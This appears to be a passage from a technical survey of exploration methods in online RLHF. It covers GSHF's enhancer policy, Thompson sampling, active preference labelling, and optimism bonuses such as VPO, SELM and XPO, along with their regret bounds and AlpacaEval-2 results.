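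2. Form the set $\Pi_t$ of policies that satisfy $\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^1_t)\le w\,u_t(\pi,\pi^1_t)$, where $w$ is a confidence width that shrinks as the batches get larger.
3. Choose as $\pi^2_t$ the policy in $\Pi_t$ with the largest $u_t(\pi,\pi^1_t)$.
4. For each of $m$ prompts, draw one response from each policy and have an annotator compare them.

The condition in step 2 lets the enhancer move away from the main policy only as far as the information justifies. A weaker KL penalty lets it move further. In the three-response example, a policy that always writes the neglected third response has a divergence of about 7.6 from the greedy policy at $\eta=10$, so the condition admits it once $w\,u_t$ reaches 0.76. At $\eta=1$ the threshold is 4.8, larger than any possible reward difference in that example.

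The set $\Pi_t$ also contains the optimal policy with high probability. To see why, start from an exact expression for the main policy's shortfall:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^1_t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big\langle\hat\theta_t-\theta^*,\,\phi(x,\pi^1_t)-\phi(x,\pi^*)\big\rangle-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi^1_t).$$

The left-hand side can't be negative, because $\pi^*$ is optimal. The inner product is at most $u_t(\pi^*,\pi^1_t)$ times the error in $\hat\theta_t$, measured along the directions already compared, and the width $w$ bounds that error. So the KL term is at most $w\,u_t(\pi^*,\pi^1_t)$, which is the condition for membership in $\Pi_t$.

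The same expression then bounds the shortfall by $w\,u_t(\pi^*,\pi^1_t)$. This is not yet useful, since nobody knows $\pi^*$ and the data may say little about it. Here the proof needs the enhancer. Because $\pi^*$ is in $\Pi_t$ and the enhancer has the largest uncertainty in that set,

$$u_t(\pi^*,\pi^1_t)\;\le\;u_t(\pi^2_t,\pi^1_t).$$

The right-hand side concerns two policies that the algorithm actually samples. Every batch reduces the uncertainty along the directions it compares, and there are only $d$ independent directions, so after roughly $d\log d$ batches there must have been one in which $u_t(\pi^2_t,\pi^1_t)$ was no larger than a constant. In that batch the main policy is close to optimal. With batches of size $d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ its shortfall is of order $\varepsilon$, and the total number of comparisons is

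$$\widetilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{B}+e^{-B}}.$$

The tilde omits logarithmic factors, and $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic function at a reward difference of $B$. Because this slope shrinks quickly as $B$ grows, $1/\gamma^2$ rises from 26 at $B=1$ to about 22,600 at $B=5$. Even with $B=1$, 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring the constants, the theorem gives about 650 batches of 260,000 comparisons each. It guarantees only that one of the policies along the way is good, so the user has to use a validation set to find it.

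The bound is therefore more useful for seeing how the data requirement grows than for deciding how many labels to buy. It may also not be tight, since *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists no matching lower bound for it. The proof keeps the negative KL term to the end but does not use it to get a faster rate, whereas later work used the curvature of the KL penalty to reach logarithmic regret.

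The displayed inequality would still hold if the enhancer could choose from all policies, so the main policy's guarantee doesn't depend on the limit on how far the enhancer may stray. Xiong and colleagues add the limit so that the enhancer also converges to the optimum, which matters when its responses go to real users. In a version with one comparison per round, they bound the two policies' average regret by about $d\sqrt T/\gamma$.

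GSHF also has a simpler option in which the reference policy supplies the second response. Uncertainty about $\pi^*$ relative to the main policy then splits into two parts:

$$u_t(\pi^*,\pi^1_t)\;\le\;u_t(\pi^*,\pi_0)+u_t(\pi_0,\pi^1_t).$$

The online comparisons reduce the second part. The first part compares the optimal policy with the reference, and the theorem relies on the starting dataset to cover it. Xiong and colleagues require an offline dataset about the same size as the online one, and note that Llama 2's developers had 1.5 million open-source comparisons and 1.4 million new ones. The offline comparisons must also cover the direction from $\pi_0$ to $\pi^*$. Xiong and colleagues expect the main policy's own samples to help with this as it approaches $\pi^*$, but the stated rate doesn't account for that help.

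In this proof, the enhancer replaces a coverage assumption. The theorem requires one or the other, but it doesn't show that greedy sampling fails when both are absent. Wu and colleagues later gave a different proof that uses the reference policy instead of the enhancer.

### What the experiments used instead

There is no formula for $u_t$ for a neural network, and Xiong and colleagues did not run the enhancer on a language model. Their smaller experiment used the simpler option of taking the second response from $\pi_0$, which puts it in class (b). They trained Open-LLaMA-3B-V2 at $\eta=10$ on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and used UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, to simulate the annotator. GSHF started with 25,000 offline comparisons and collected 52,000 more over three rounds, while the offline methods had all 77,000 from the start.

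| Method | New labels during training | Reward from UltraRM | Score against offline DPO, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | None | 0.27 | – |
| Offline DPO | None | 2.15 | 0.50 |
| RSO | None | 2.25 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step RSO | None | 2.59 | 0.57 |
| GSHF with $\pi_0$ | 52,000 | 2.67 | 0.65 |

RSO fits a reward model to the offline data and uses it to accept or reject samples so that the accepted ones resemble draws from the reward model's Gibbs policy. It then labels these samples with the same reward model and runs DPO on them. The multi-step version, also from Xiong and colleagues, approaches the Gibbs policy in stages. It uses no new annotator labels, yet it achieves about 85 per cent of GSHF's gain in reward over offline DPO. On prompts from a different dataset, GPT-4 rated the two about equally (0.60 for multi-step RSO and 0.59 for GSHF), though the GPT-4 scores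 rest on only 100 prompts per dataset, so small differences mean little. Much of the improvement seems to come from training on samples near the target policy, whether an annotator or a reward model labels them.

The larger experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and replaced the enhancer with best-of-8 sampling, so in practice it belongs to class (c). After three rounds, the model won 24.2 per cent of AlpacaEval-2 comparisons with the length correction and 30.5 per cent without it. A stronger reward model and a better set of prompts later raised the length-corrected figure to 34.8 per cent, with no change in the exploration rule.

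Xiong and colleagues justify best-of-8 as a way to move the second policy away from the main one while keeping the divergence between them moderate. Like the best-against-worst rule in *RLHF Workflow*, it does not account for how much evidence supports a score. They report no ablation of the selection step.

### The enhancer under general preferences

Ye and colleagues applied the same two-policy design to the general preference model, partly because such a model can predict preferences more accurately. A LLaMA3-8B model trained to predict which of two responses wins was right 94.8 per cent of the time on a reasoning benchmark, against 87.8 per cent for a Bradley–Terry reward model with the same base and data. They also doubted that offline data could ever provide good coverage, since models can be far apart. The average KL divergence between Google's 7-billion and 2-billion-parameter Gemma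 chat models, for example, was 456.

The main policy is now the Nash equilibrium of the KL-regularised game under the estimated preferences $\hat P_t$. The enhancer maximises a ratio between possible error on new comparisons and error on old ones:

$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_x\big[P(x,\pi^1_t,\pi^2)-\hat P_t(x,\pi^1_t,\pi^2)\big]\big|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\tfrac1m\sum_{\text{past}}\big(P-\hat P_t\big)^2}}.$$

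Here $P(x,\pi^1,\pi^2)$ is the probability that a response from $\pi^1$ beats one from $\pi^2$, and the sum runs over all pairs already labelled. This is a version of the uncertainty that underlies the eluder dimension, applied to win probabilities between policies.

The guarantee concerns the main policy's value against the strongest possible opponent, which is unknown. The enhancer deals with this as it dealt with the unknown $\pi^*$ in GSHF. It is always chosen as the opponent with the largest ratio, and a variant of the eluder dimension bounds the sum of the squared ratios over all rounds. After twice as many rounds as that dimension, at least one round has a squared ratio of 1/2 or less. In that round, the data constrain the main policy's result against every opponent, including the strongest.

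With $T$ rounds, the theorem sets the batch size at

$$m=\frac{18\,T\,\log(2T|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. If the dimension were only 10 and $\mathcal P$ had a million members, then reaching $\varepsilon=0.1$ with 95 per cent confidence would take 20 rounds of about 740,000 comparisons. Wu and colleagues work out that the result implies regret of order $\sqrt T$, and they credit it to optimism in the form of the enhancer.

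Ye and colleagues put the exploration into the enhancer rather than raising the main policy's value estimate, because this keeps the main policy an ordinary equilibrium that known algorithms can approximate. They approximated it using self-play with the IPO loss. The enhancer was still hard to compute, so they replaced it with a knock-out tournament. They sampled four responses from the main policy, compared them in pairs, and used the winner as the second response.

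A tournament finds a strong response among four candidates in only three comparisons. But it doesn't measure uncertainty, and under the general preference model its winner may depend on the order of the matches. In the three-way cycle that Munos and colleagues describe, whichever response skips the opening match is the most likely winner. Ye and colleagues define the tournament with the true preference oracle as its judge. With human annotators, this would add three judgements per prompt before the comparison that goes into the data.

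Their experiment began with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and 60,000 training prompts, and a LLaMA3-8B preference model supplied simulated labels. In each of three rounds, they refitted the preference estimate to all the data and retrained the policy from $\pi_0$. The resulting policy beat offline IPO in 78 per cent of comparisons, judged by the same LLaMA3-8B model that had labelled the data. On AlpacaEval-2, with GPT-4 as a separate judge, it scored 17.7 per cent, while offline IPO and offline DPO both scored about 9.3 per cent.

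Every baseline in that experiment was offline and no ablation removed the tournament, so the comparison does not separate the effects of fresh data, repeated retraining and the tournament. In the same period, Guo and colleagues got a clear gain over offline DPO with two ordinary samples per prompt, which makes it rather likely that fresh data accounts for much of the difference here too. Ye and colleagues analysed an algorithm in class (d) but ran one in class (c).

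### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, explores by drawing a reward function from the posterior (the learner's beliefs given the data) instead of searching for the most uncertain policy. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the standard procedure, in which the learner then takes the action that scores highest under the sampled reward function. The probability of taking an action is therefore about equal to the probability the learner assigns to that action being the best, and the learner explores less as the posterior narrows.

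In the three-response example, suppose the learner starts with a uniform belief about the third reward between 0 and 1. The third response's single loss takes the maximum-likelihood estimate of that reward to 0, but the posterior still gives it a 43 per cent chance of exceeding the second response's 0.5. A learner that takes the top-scoring response therefore chooses the third one in 43 per cent of rounds.

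If the learner instead samples from the Gibbs policy of each drawn reward, the effect of drawing rewards from the posterior depends on $\eta$. At $\eta=10$, the third response appears about once in five rounds, compared with once in 2,000 under greedy sampling. At $\eta=1$, where the penalty is stronger, the posterior has little effect, and the third response appears once in 77 rounds, compared with once in 126.

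A comparison needs two different responses, but two sampled reward functions may give the same response the highest score. Double Thompson sampling therefore redraws the second reward function until its highest-scoring response differs from the one already chosen. In the example, this always pairs the second response with the third, which is the most useful comparison for the learner.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), which introduced an agent called SEA, separates two uses of the comparisons. If the system is serving users while it learns, both responses should be good, and SEA's idealised algorithm uses the double draw. If crowdworkers are labelling data and only the final model matters, the second response can be poor as long as the comparison is informative. The rule then becomes

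$$y'_t=\arg\max_{b}\;\mathrm{Var}\big[\sigma\big(r(x_t,y_t)-r(x_t,b)\big)\big],$$

where $y_t$ is the first response and the variance is over reward functions $r$ drawn from the posterior. This is close to the enhancer of Xiong and colleagues, since it looks for the response whose result against the first is most uncertain. It has no KL limit, because a poor second response costs nothing in this setting.

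An exact posterior over large reward models is infeasible to store, so *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) combines double Thompson sampling with an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra random input along with the prompt and response. Each value of that input gives a different plausible reward function. Training makes these functions agree where there are many comparisons, but they can still disagree elsewhere. An ensemble is the simplest case, with the extra input selecting one member. For each Thompson sample, the learner draws a value of the extra input and scores the candidate responses with the resulting function.

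Both of SEA's rules require a maximum over every possible response, which is intractable, so any practical version has to choose from a limited number of sampled candidate responses. Even a perfect posterior can't select a response that isn't among them, so posterior sampling is limited by the coverage of the model that produced the samples. In the example at $\eta=10$, eight samples from the greedy policy include the third response for one prompt in 250, and eight from the reference policy include it for one prompt in 13.

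These methods belong to class (d), but their selection step also resembles class (c). An ablation should keep the candidates and the ensemble, but score candidates by the ensemble's average instead of by a random member. Even then, the result wouldn't transfer directly to KL-regularised sampling. SEA's idealised rule takes the top-scoring response, so all of its randomness comes from the posterior, and replacing the posterior with a point estimate makes the rule deterministic. Under the Gibbs policy, the same replacement leaves greedy sampling, which still tries the third response occasionally. If removing the posterior from SEA's rule greatly reduced performance, that would be evidence against argmax selection, but only weak evidence against relying on the KL penalty.

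A gain from SEA could also come from its learned reward model, which simulates extra labels for training the policy. This can be seen as a case of Dyna, an older design in which the learner builds a model from real experience and then trains on experience that the model simulates. The policy can then learn more from each real label even if SEA does not choose better responses to label.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

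Work on active querying is motivated by the cost of labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) groups epistemic networks, SEA and label-selection methods as one line of research on sample efficiency. To assess exploration, these methods need to be separated, because a method can need fewer labels either by finding better responses or by skipping comparisons whose answers it can already predict. Skipping predictable comparisons is useful, but it does not change the distribution of responses.

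The linear model shows how close the two can be mathematically. One approach to label selection, D-optimal design, chooses comparisons that make the determinant of $\Sigma$ as large as possible. Adding a comparison with feature difference $z$ changes the determinant by the factor

$$\frac{\det(\Sigma+zz^\top)}{\det\Sigma}=1+\|z\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The best pair to label next is therefore the one with the largest $\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, the same quantity as in GSHF. GSHF's enhancer searches over policies for a large difference $z$ and may generate new responses, whereas a label-selection method searches a list of existing pairs.

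*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces BAL-PM, which selects comparisons from an existing list. It picks those on which the preference model is uncertain, with an added term that favours prompts from thinly covered regions of feature space. This term helps because uncertainty estimates for large models are biased, and because batches labelled in parallel can otherwise fill up with near-duplicates. The experiments use existing human-preference datasets of Reddit posts and news articles. No policy generates responses during selection, so BAL-PM can reduce labelling but cannot find responses outside the datasets.

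*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) was among the first to state the problem formally, as a contextual dueling bandit in which the learner also chooses the context. Its method estimates each response's Borda score, its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival, and uses confidence bounds on that score to decide what to query. For language models, it estimates the bounds using dropout, switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the predictions change.

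Das (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, makes the strongest theoretical claim for choosing prompts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, active selection reduces the policy's shortfall at the rate $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ labels, whereas choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a constant shortfall. For example, if one prompt in 100,000 carries the only information about some part of the reward, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A policy that then does badly on that prompt loses a great deal if judged on its worst prompt, but almost nothing in $J$, which averages over prompts. The result concerns missed prompts and doesn't show that the policy's own sampling overlooks good responses.

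*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) gives a more direct estimate of the reduction in labels. Its theoretical algorithm has regret of order $d^2/\Delta$ and needs about $d^2/\Delta^2$ queries, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best response and the alternatives across all prompts. Up to logarithms, neither bound grows with the number of rounds, because the learner stops querying once it can tell the responses apart. But reducing $\Delta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of queries by 100, and the gap may be small in practice because language models often have several nearly equal ways to phrase an answer. The practical version, ADPO, matched DPO with about half the preference labels. This supports querying less often, but it doesn't show that ADPO explores, which would require finding responses that ordinary sampling misses.

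*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) works with the online DPO loop and avoids any change to the model. It uses two scores. The first is the entropy of the model's responses to a prompt, estimated from $N$ samples:

$$\mathcal H(x)\approx-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\log\pi(a^n\mid x).$$

The second is the model's certainty about which of two responses wins, calculated from the reward implicit in DPO. Both take little compute, but neither measures how much evidence supports an estimate, and the entropy score can steer queries away from a neglected response. In the three-response example, the reference policy has an entropy of 0.36 because it nearly always writes the first response. A prompt with three equally likely paraphrases of one answer has an entropy of 1.10. Selecting by entropy would therefore send the annotator the paraphrases instead of the prompt whose best response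 nobody has properly tested.

Selection can still help exploration if generating samples takes far fewer resources than labelling them. A learner could generate thousands of responses and request labels only for the rare ones that look informative. In the three-response example, this may be practical at $\eta=10$, but $\eta=20$ requires about a hundred times as many samples. Most of the label-selection methods fall outside the five classes because they choose prompts or decide whether to request a label. Those that choose among several samples for the same prompt are closest to class (c).

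*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests this kind of selection in online DPO by comparing a two-step rule with random choice at the same budget. The rule, modelled on the 2024 method, filters first by the policy's uncertainty and then by the reward margin. As the title indicates, it has trouble improving on random choice. One plausible reason is that a strong pretrained model already produces varied and relevant candidates, which leaves less for a selection rule to add. This is evidence against using elaborate rules to select among samples from the current policy, but it doesn't apply to responses that the policy almost never produces, because neither arm of the comparison would contain them.

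## 2024: exploration bonuses built into the loss

An exploration bonus changes the policy itself, so it can find responses that the model almost never produces, which choosing among the model's samples can't do. The bonus depends on an uncertainty estimate, which Xiong and colleagues could write down only for linear rewards. Three papers from May 2024 avoided this problem by adding a single term to the DPO loss. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO, *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM, and Xie and colleagues introduced XPO.

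### Optimism without an uncertainty estimate

All three methods use the form of optimism described earlier, which favours reward functions with a high achievable value:

$$R_{t+1}=\arg\max_R\Big\{-\ell(R,\mathcal D_t)+\alpha\,J^*(R)\Big\},\qquad J^*(R)=\max_\pi J(R,\pi).$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-loss on the comparisons $\mathcal D_t$, and $J^*(R)$ is the value of the best policy if $R$ were the true reward. A reward function can raise $J^*$ without fitting the comparisons any worse by giving a high reward to a response that nobody has compared, and its Gibbs policy then generates that response. Cen and colleagues trace the idea to work from 1982 on controlling Markov chains.

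Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparison probabilities depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward therefore leaves the fit unchanged but raises $J^*$ by 5, so an optimistic learner could raise $J^*$ without limit. To prevent this, Cen and colleagues allow only reward functions that average zero over the responses of a fixed calibration policy, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average reward of the reference policy's responses, which has the same effect as Cen and colleagues' constraint with $\pi_{\text{cal}}=\pi_0$.

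This condition also makes $J^*$ easy to compute. Rearranging the Gibbs formula gives, for every response $a$,

$$\frac1\eta\log Z_R(x)=R(x,a)-\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi_R(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

The left-hand side, averaged over prompts, is exactly $J^*(R)$. It doesn't depend on $a$, so the right-hand side can be averaged over any distribution of responses. Averaging over $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ removes the reward term and leaves

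$$J^*(R)=-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\log\frac{\pi_R(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

Writing the fit in DPO's terms as well, and dropping the part that doesn't depend on $\pi$, turns the whole problem into a loss on the policy:

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal D_t)+\frac{\alpha}{\eta}\,\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\log\pi(a\mid x)\Big\}.$$

The loss no longer contains a nested maximisation. A developer samples responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ and adds their log-probabilities to the loss, so that training makes those responses less likely.

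With $\pi_{\text{cal}}=\pi_0$, the optimism term equals $\alpha/\eta$ times $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which the learner tries to increase. This is compatible with the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, because that penalty (which uses the divergence in the opposite direction) is already part of $J^*$. If the best policy under some reward function is far from $\pi_0$ despite the penalty, that reward function implies a large gain over $\pi_0$, which is why the optimism term favours it.

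The three-response example shows how the amount of evidence affects the optimistic fit. The third response has lost its only comparison, so its estimated reward is 0. At $\eta=10$, with the other two estimates held fixed and $\pi_{\text{cal}}=\pi_0$, raising that estimate to 1 increases $J^*$ by 0.24 and worsens the log-loss by 0.57. The optimistic fit therefore raises the estimate once $\alpha$ exceeds about 2.4, and the resulting policy writes the third response 92 per cent of the time. If the third response lost to the first again, the threshold would be 4.8. Each further comparison makes an optimistic estimate harder to maintain, even though the learner never computes an uncertainty. At $\eta=1$, the threshold is about 160 after just one lost comparison, because the KL penalty leaves so little to gain from the third response.

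In a table of three responses, the probability taken from the common ones has only one neglected response to go to. In a language model it could go anywhere, including to nonsense. Zhang and colleagues argue that the bonus is selective. They observe that DPO by itself already moves probability away from the reference policy's responses, and indiscriminately towards unseen ones. Their theorem states that the bonus lowers the probability of responses from the policy with the lowest implied reward, subject to a KL penalty. But solving for that policy always gives $\pi_0$ itself, since

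$$\pi\,e^{-\eta\hat r}=\pi\cdot\frac{\pi_0}{\pi}=\pi_0\qquad\text{when}\qquad \hat r=\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}.$$

So the theorem restates that the bonus makes the reference policy's responses less likely, without showing which responses become more likely. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* later argued that such bonuses can fail to be optimistic at all.

Reversing the sign of $\alpha$ makes the loss pessimistic, which suits a fixed dataset because it discourages high reward estimates that the data don't support. Cen and colleagues use the same loss for online and offline learning.

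### The lower bound for Online DPO

Xie and colleagues make the strongest case that something like this bonus is necessary. They note that people and models can often check a proof or a program more easily than they can write one. A model that kept proposing new answers and learning from the results of checking them might therefore improve well beyond its starting point. But they argue that a model is unlikely to come up with novel, correct proofs by chance.

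Their lower bound applies to Online DPO with both responses drawn from the current policy. For any $\eta>8/\log 2\approx 11.5$ and any $T\le\frac12e^{\eta/8}$, there is a problem with two possible responses where, with constant probability, every policy up to and including the one computed after round $T$ is at least 1/8 below the optimum.

The better response has reward 1 and the other has reward 1/2. The reference policy generates the better one with probability $e^{-\eta/8}$. The learner chooses between only two policies, $\pi_0$ and the optimum $\pi^*$.

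1. The learner starts at $\pi_0$. With probability at least $1-2e^{-\eta/8}$, both its draws are the worse response.
2. The annotator compares this response with itself. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, so the loss is $\log 2$ whatever the policy.
3. The data therefore can't distinguish $\pi_0$ from $\pi^*$. The proof breaks the tie in favour of $\pi_0$, and the next round begins exactly like the first.

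Over $\frac12e^{\eta/8}$ rounds, the chance that the learner never draws the better response is about $1/e$, or 37 per cent.

| $\eta$ | Chance that $\pi_0$ writes the better response | Rounds covered by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 4.5 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 40 | 1 in 148 | 74 |
| 80 | 1 in 22,000 | 11,000 |
| 160 | 1 in 485 million | 240 million |

Each increase of about 5.5 in $\eta$ doubles the number of rounds. The figure of 1/8 is conservative, as the learner's actual shortfall at $\eta=20$ is about 0.33. The learner may remain stuck even after drawing the better response, because that response loses to the other 38 per cent of the time, and after a single loss $\pi_0$ still fits better than $\pi^*$.

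The tie-breaking rule matters because a learner that broke the tie the other way would be optimal after one round. But the rule is a fair assumption about gradient training. When a response is compared with itself, the gradient of the DPO loss is exactly zero, so a policy initialised at $\pi_0$ stays there.

The growth is exponential because the proof uses a different reference policy $\pi_0$ for each $\eta$, making the better response rarer as $\eta$ increases. If $\pi_0$ were fixed, a learner whose policy stayed at $\pi_0$ would draw the better response at the same rate for every $\eta$. The waits in the three-response example do grow with $\eta$ for a fixed $\pi_0$, but that is because a decent second response takes probability away from the best one. The theorem therefore shows that any guarantee for Online DPO that covers every reference policy must include a term exponential in $\eta$.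 The later guarantees for greedy sampling are consistent with this, since their constants contain such exponentials.

Xie and colleagues add that the same conclusion holds for iterative and offline DPO. It also holds for reference-paired sampling without a bonus, because the current policy in this construction never leaves $\pi_0$, so drawing the second response from $\pi_0$ changes nothing. Adding the bonus with any positive $\alpha$ solves the problem after one round. The data leave a tie between policies, and the bonus breaks it in favour of $\pi^*$, which gives less probability to the reference policy's usual response.

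How far this applies to language models depends on the scale of the rewards. Most of the recipes that keep a penalty use $\eta=10$, as do the XPO experiments, and this is below the theorem's threshold if the rewards are 1 and 1/2. If the rewards were 5 and 2.5, $\eta=10$ would be equivalent to $\eta=50$ in the original, and the argument would cover about 260 rounds, with a shortfall five times as large. A language model also seldom produces the same long response twice, so it usually learns something from its comparisons. Whether what it learns carries over to the missing response depends on how the model generalises.

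### How the guarantees depend on $\eta$

XPO takes $\pi_{\text{cal}}=\pi_0$ and draws one response from the current policy and the other, $\tilde a_i$, from $\pi_0$. The reference responses serve twice, once in the comparisons and once in the bonus:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_\pi\Big\{\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal D_t)+\alpha\sum_{i\le t}\log\pi(\tilde a_i\mid x_i)\Big\}.$$

In this version, $\alpha$ absorbs the factor $1/\eta$. After $T$ rounds the user picks the best policy with validation data. Ignoring constants, its shortfall is at most

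$$(V+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the policy class $\Pi$ must contain the optimal policy, and $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. The coverability $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible sampling distribution covers the whole class. The constant $V$ bounds how far policies may depart from the reference policy $\pi_0$, with $|\log(\pi/\pi_0)|\le\eta V$, and is usually about $R_{\max}$.

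The guarantee has no factor of $e^\eta$, but $\eta$ can still affect it through the coverability, because a weaker penalty allows more concentrated policies into the class. This hardly matters when there are few responses. Sampling every response equally often shows that coverability is at most the number of responses, however weak the penalty, and that number is 2 in the lower-bound problem and 3 in the three-response example. A language model has too many possible responses for this bound to be useful, so the guarantee is informative only if the policies in the class resemble one another. For policies built on $d$ linear features, a more general version of the theorem replaces coverability with a quantity of order $d$.

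The number of comparisons needed depends more strongly on the reward range. It grows with $e^{4R_{\max}}$, which is 55 for a range of 1 and 485 million for a range of 5. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model, in which a very strong response nearly always wins, so a comparison reveals little about how much better it is. They also point out that the bonus makes the loss non-convex, and expect the loss to become harder to minimise as $\eta$ grows. The theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum, so part of the difficulty at large $\eta$ may have moved from collecting data to training on it.

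VPO draws both responses from the current policy. For rewards linear in $d$ features, with parameter vectors no longer than $C$, Cen and colleagues prove

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\le\widetilde O\Big(e^{\,2C+\eta C}\sqrt{\kappa\,d\,T}\Big),\qquad \kappa=\sup_{x,a}\frac{\pi_{\text{cal}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

Xie and colleagues wrote that VPO's guarantee, unlike theirs, is exponential in the KL parameter, and the two theorems confirm this. With $C=1$, VPO's exponential factor is 20 at $\eta=1$ and about 163,000 at $\eta=10$. The number of comparisons needed for a given average error grows with the square of this factor, which is about 26 billion at $\eta=10$.

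The two losses are the same when $\pi_{\text{cal}}=\pi_0$, apart from the scaling of $\alpha$, so the bonus can't explain the difference. The difference probably comes from the sampling rule. Both proofs have to control the error in the estimated reward relative to its average over a fixed policy, because that average sets the level of the rewards. XPO compares against responses from that fixed policy in every round. VPO compares two responses from the current policy, which may give some of the calibration policy's responses only $e^{-2\eta C}$ times their reference probability. Carrying error bounds from one policy to the other loosens them by the square root of the inverse ratio, $e^{\eta C}$, which matches the factor in the theorem. This agrees with the reason Xie and colleagues give for reference pairing, which they don't prove.

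| | Both responses from the current policy | Second response from $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Online DPO: up to $\tfrac12e^{\eta/8}$ rounds without success | The same failure, on the same problem |
| Bonus | VPO: upper bound contains $e^{\eta C}$ | XPO: no explicit $e^{\eta}$ |

Only the combination of the bonus and reference pairing has been proved to avoid the exponential factor. VPO's entry is an upper bound, so a better analysis might remove the factor. VPO also solves the problem on which Online DPO fails.

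SELM's guarantee came in a later version of its paper, with a proof technique that Zhang and colleagues credit to Xie and colleagues. If every policy in the class satisfies $|\log(\pi/\pi_0)|\le L$, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{PGEC}}\;e^{2L}\;T\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)},$$

where $d_{\text{PGEC}}$ is a relative of the eluder dimension and is of order $d$ for linear features. The bound has no visible $\eta$, but for rewards between 0 and 1 the log-ratio of a Gibbs policy can be as large as $\eta$. Taking $L=\eta$ gives a factor of $e^\eta$, so as written SELM's guarantee deteriorates with $\eta$ much as VPO's does. This may only reflect how the assumption is stated, since the XPO proof keeps the reward range and the log-ratio apart. Zhang and colleagues say that the theorem covers a version closer to XPO than the one they tested.

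All three bounds grow like $\sqrt T$ in total regret, or $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the number of comparisons, and none improves on that rate when the KL penalty is strong. Xie and colleagues mention in passing that tighter bounds should be possible in that case.

### Scores with and without the bonus

The XPO experiment follows the recipe of Dong and colleagues, using their supervised version of Llama-3-8B, their three sets of prompts and an 8-billion-parameter preference model as the annotator. It keeps $\eta=10$ and measures the penalty from the supervised model throughout. But it draws both responses from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warn against in their theory and which their coverability theorem doesn't cover. Sampling this way makes the comparison with iterative DPO cleaner, because the bonus is the only difference between the two.

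SELM started from two models, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model after a first round of ordinary DPO and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had RLHF. It used the 61,000 stored preference pairs in UltraFeedback, with new labels from PairRM, a small ranking model. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote one new response per prompt, PairRM ranked it with the two stored responses, and training used the best and the worst. If the new response ranked in the middle, the pair stayed the same. After each round, the new policy became the reference for the next. If all three rounds fitted the same reward, the final policy would be the Gibbs policy at $3\eta$, so the KL penalty was weaker than its coefficient suggests.

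Cen and colleagues repeated the Zephyr experiment with VPO and the best settings from the SELM paper. They took the DPO baseline scores from that paper rather than rerunning the baseline.

The first column of scores below gives each experiment's closest result to offline DPO. For Zephyr it is DPO on stored preference pairs, and for XPO it is the first DPO round, which uses only samples from the supervised model. All scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval-2.

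| Method and base model | One round of DPO on fixed data | Iterative DPO, last round | With the bonus, last round | Difference due to the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B supervised | 23.27 | 27.33 | 29.35 | +2.02 |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 15.41 | 22.19 | 24.25 | +2.06 |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | 33.17 | 34.67 | +1.50 |
| VPO, Zephyr-7B | 15.41 | 22.19 | 22.15 | −0.04 |

Most of the improvement over fixed data comes from collecting new responses. XPO gains 6.1 points over the first DPO round, and iterative DPO without a bonus gains 4.1, so the bonus accounts for about a third of XPO's gain. It accounts for just under a quarter of SELM's gain on Zephyr and none of VPO's. These estimates assume that all of iterative DPO's gain comes from new responses, although the later rounds also used more prompts.

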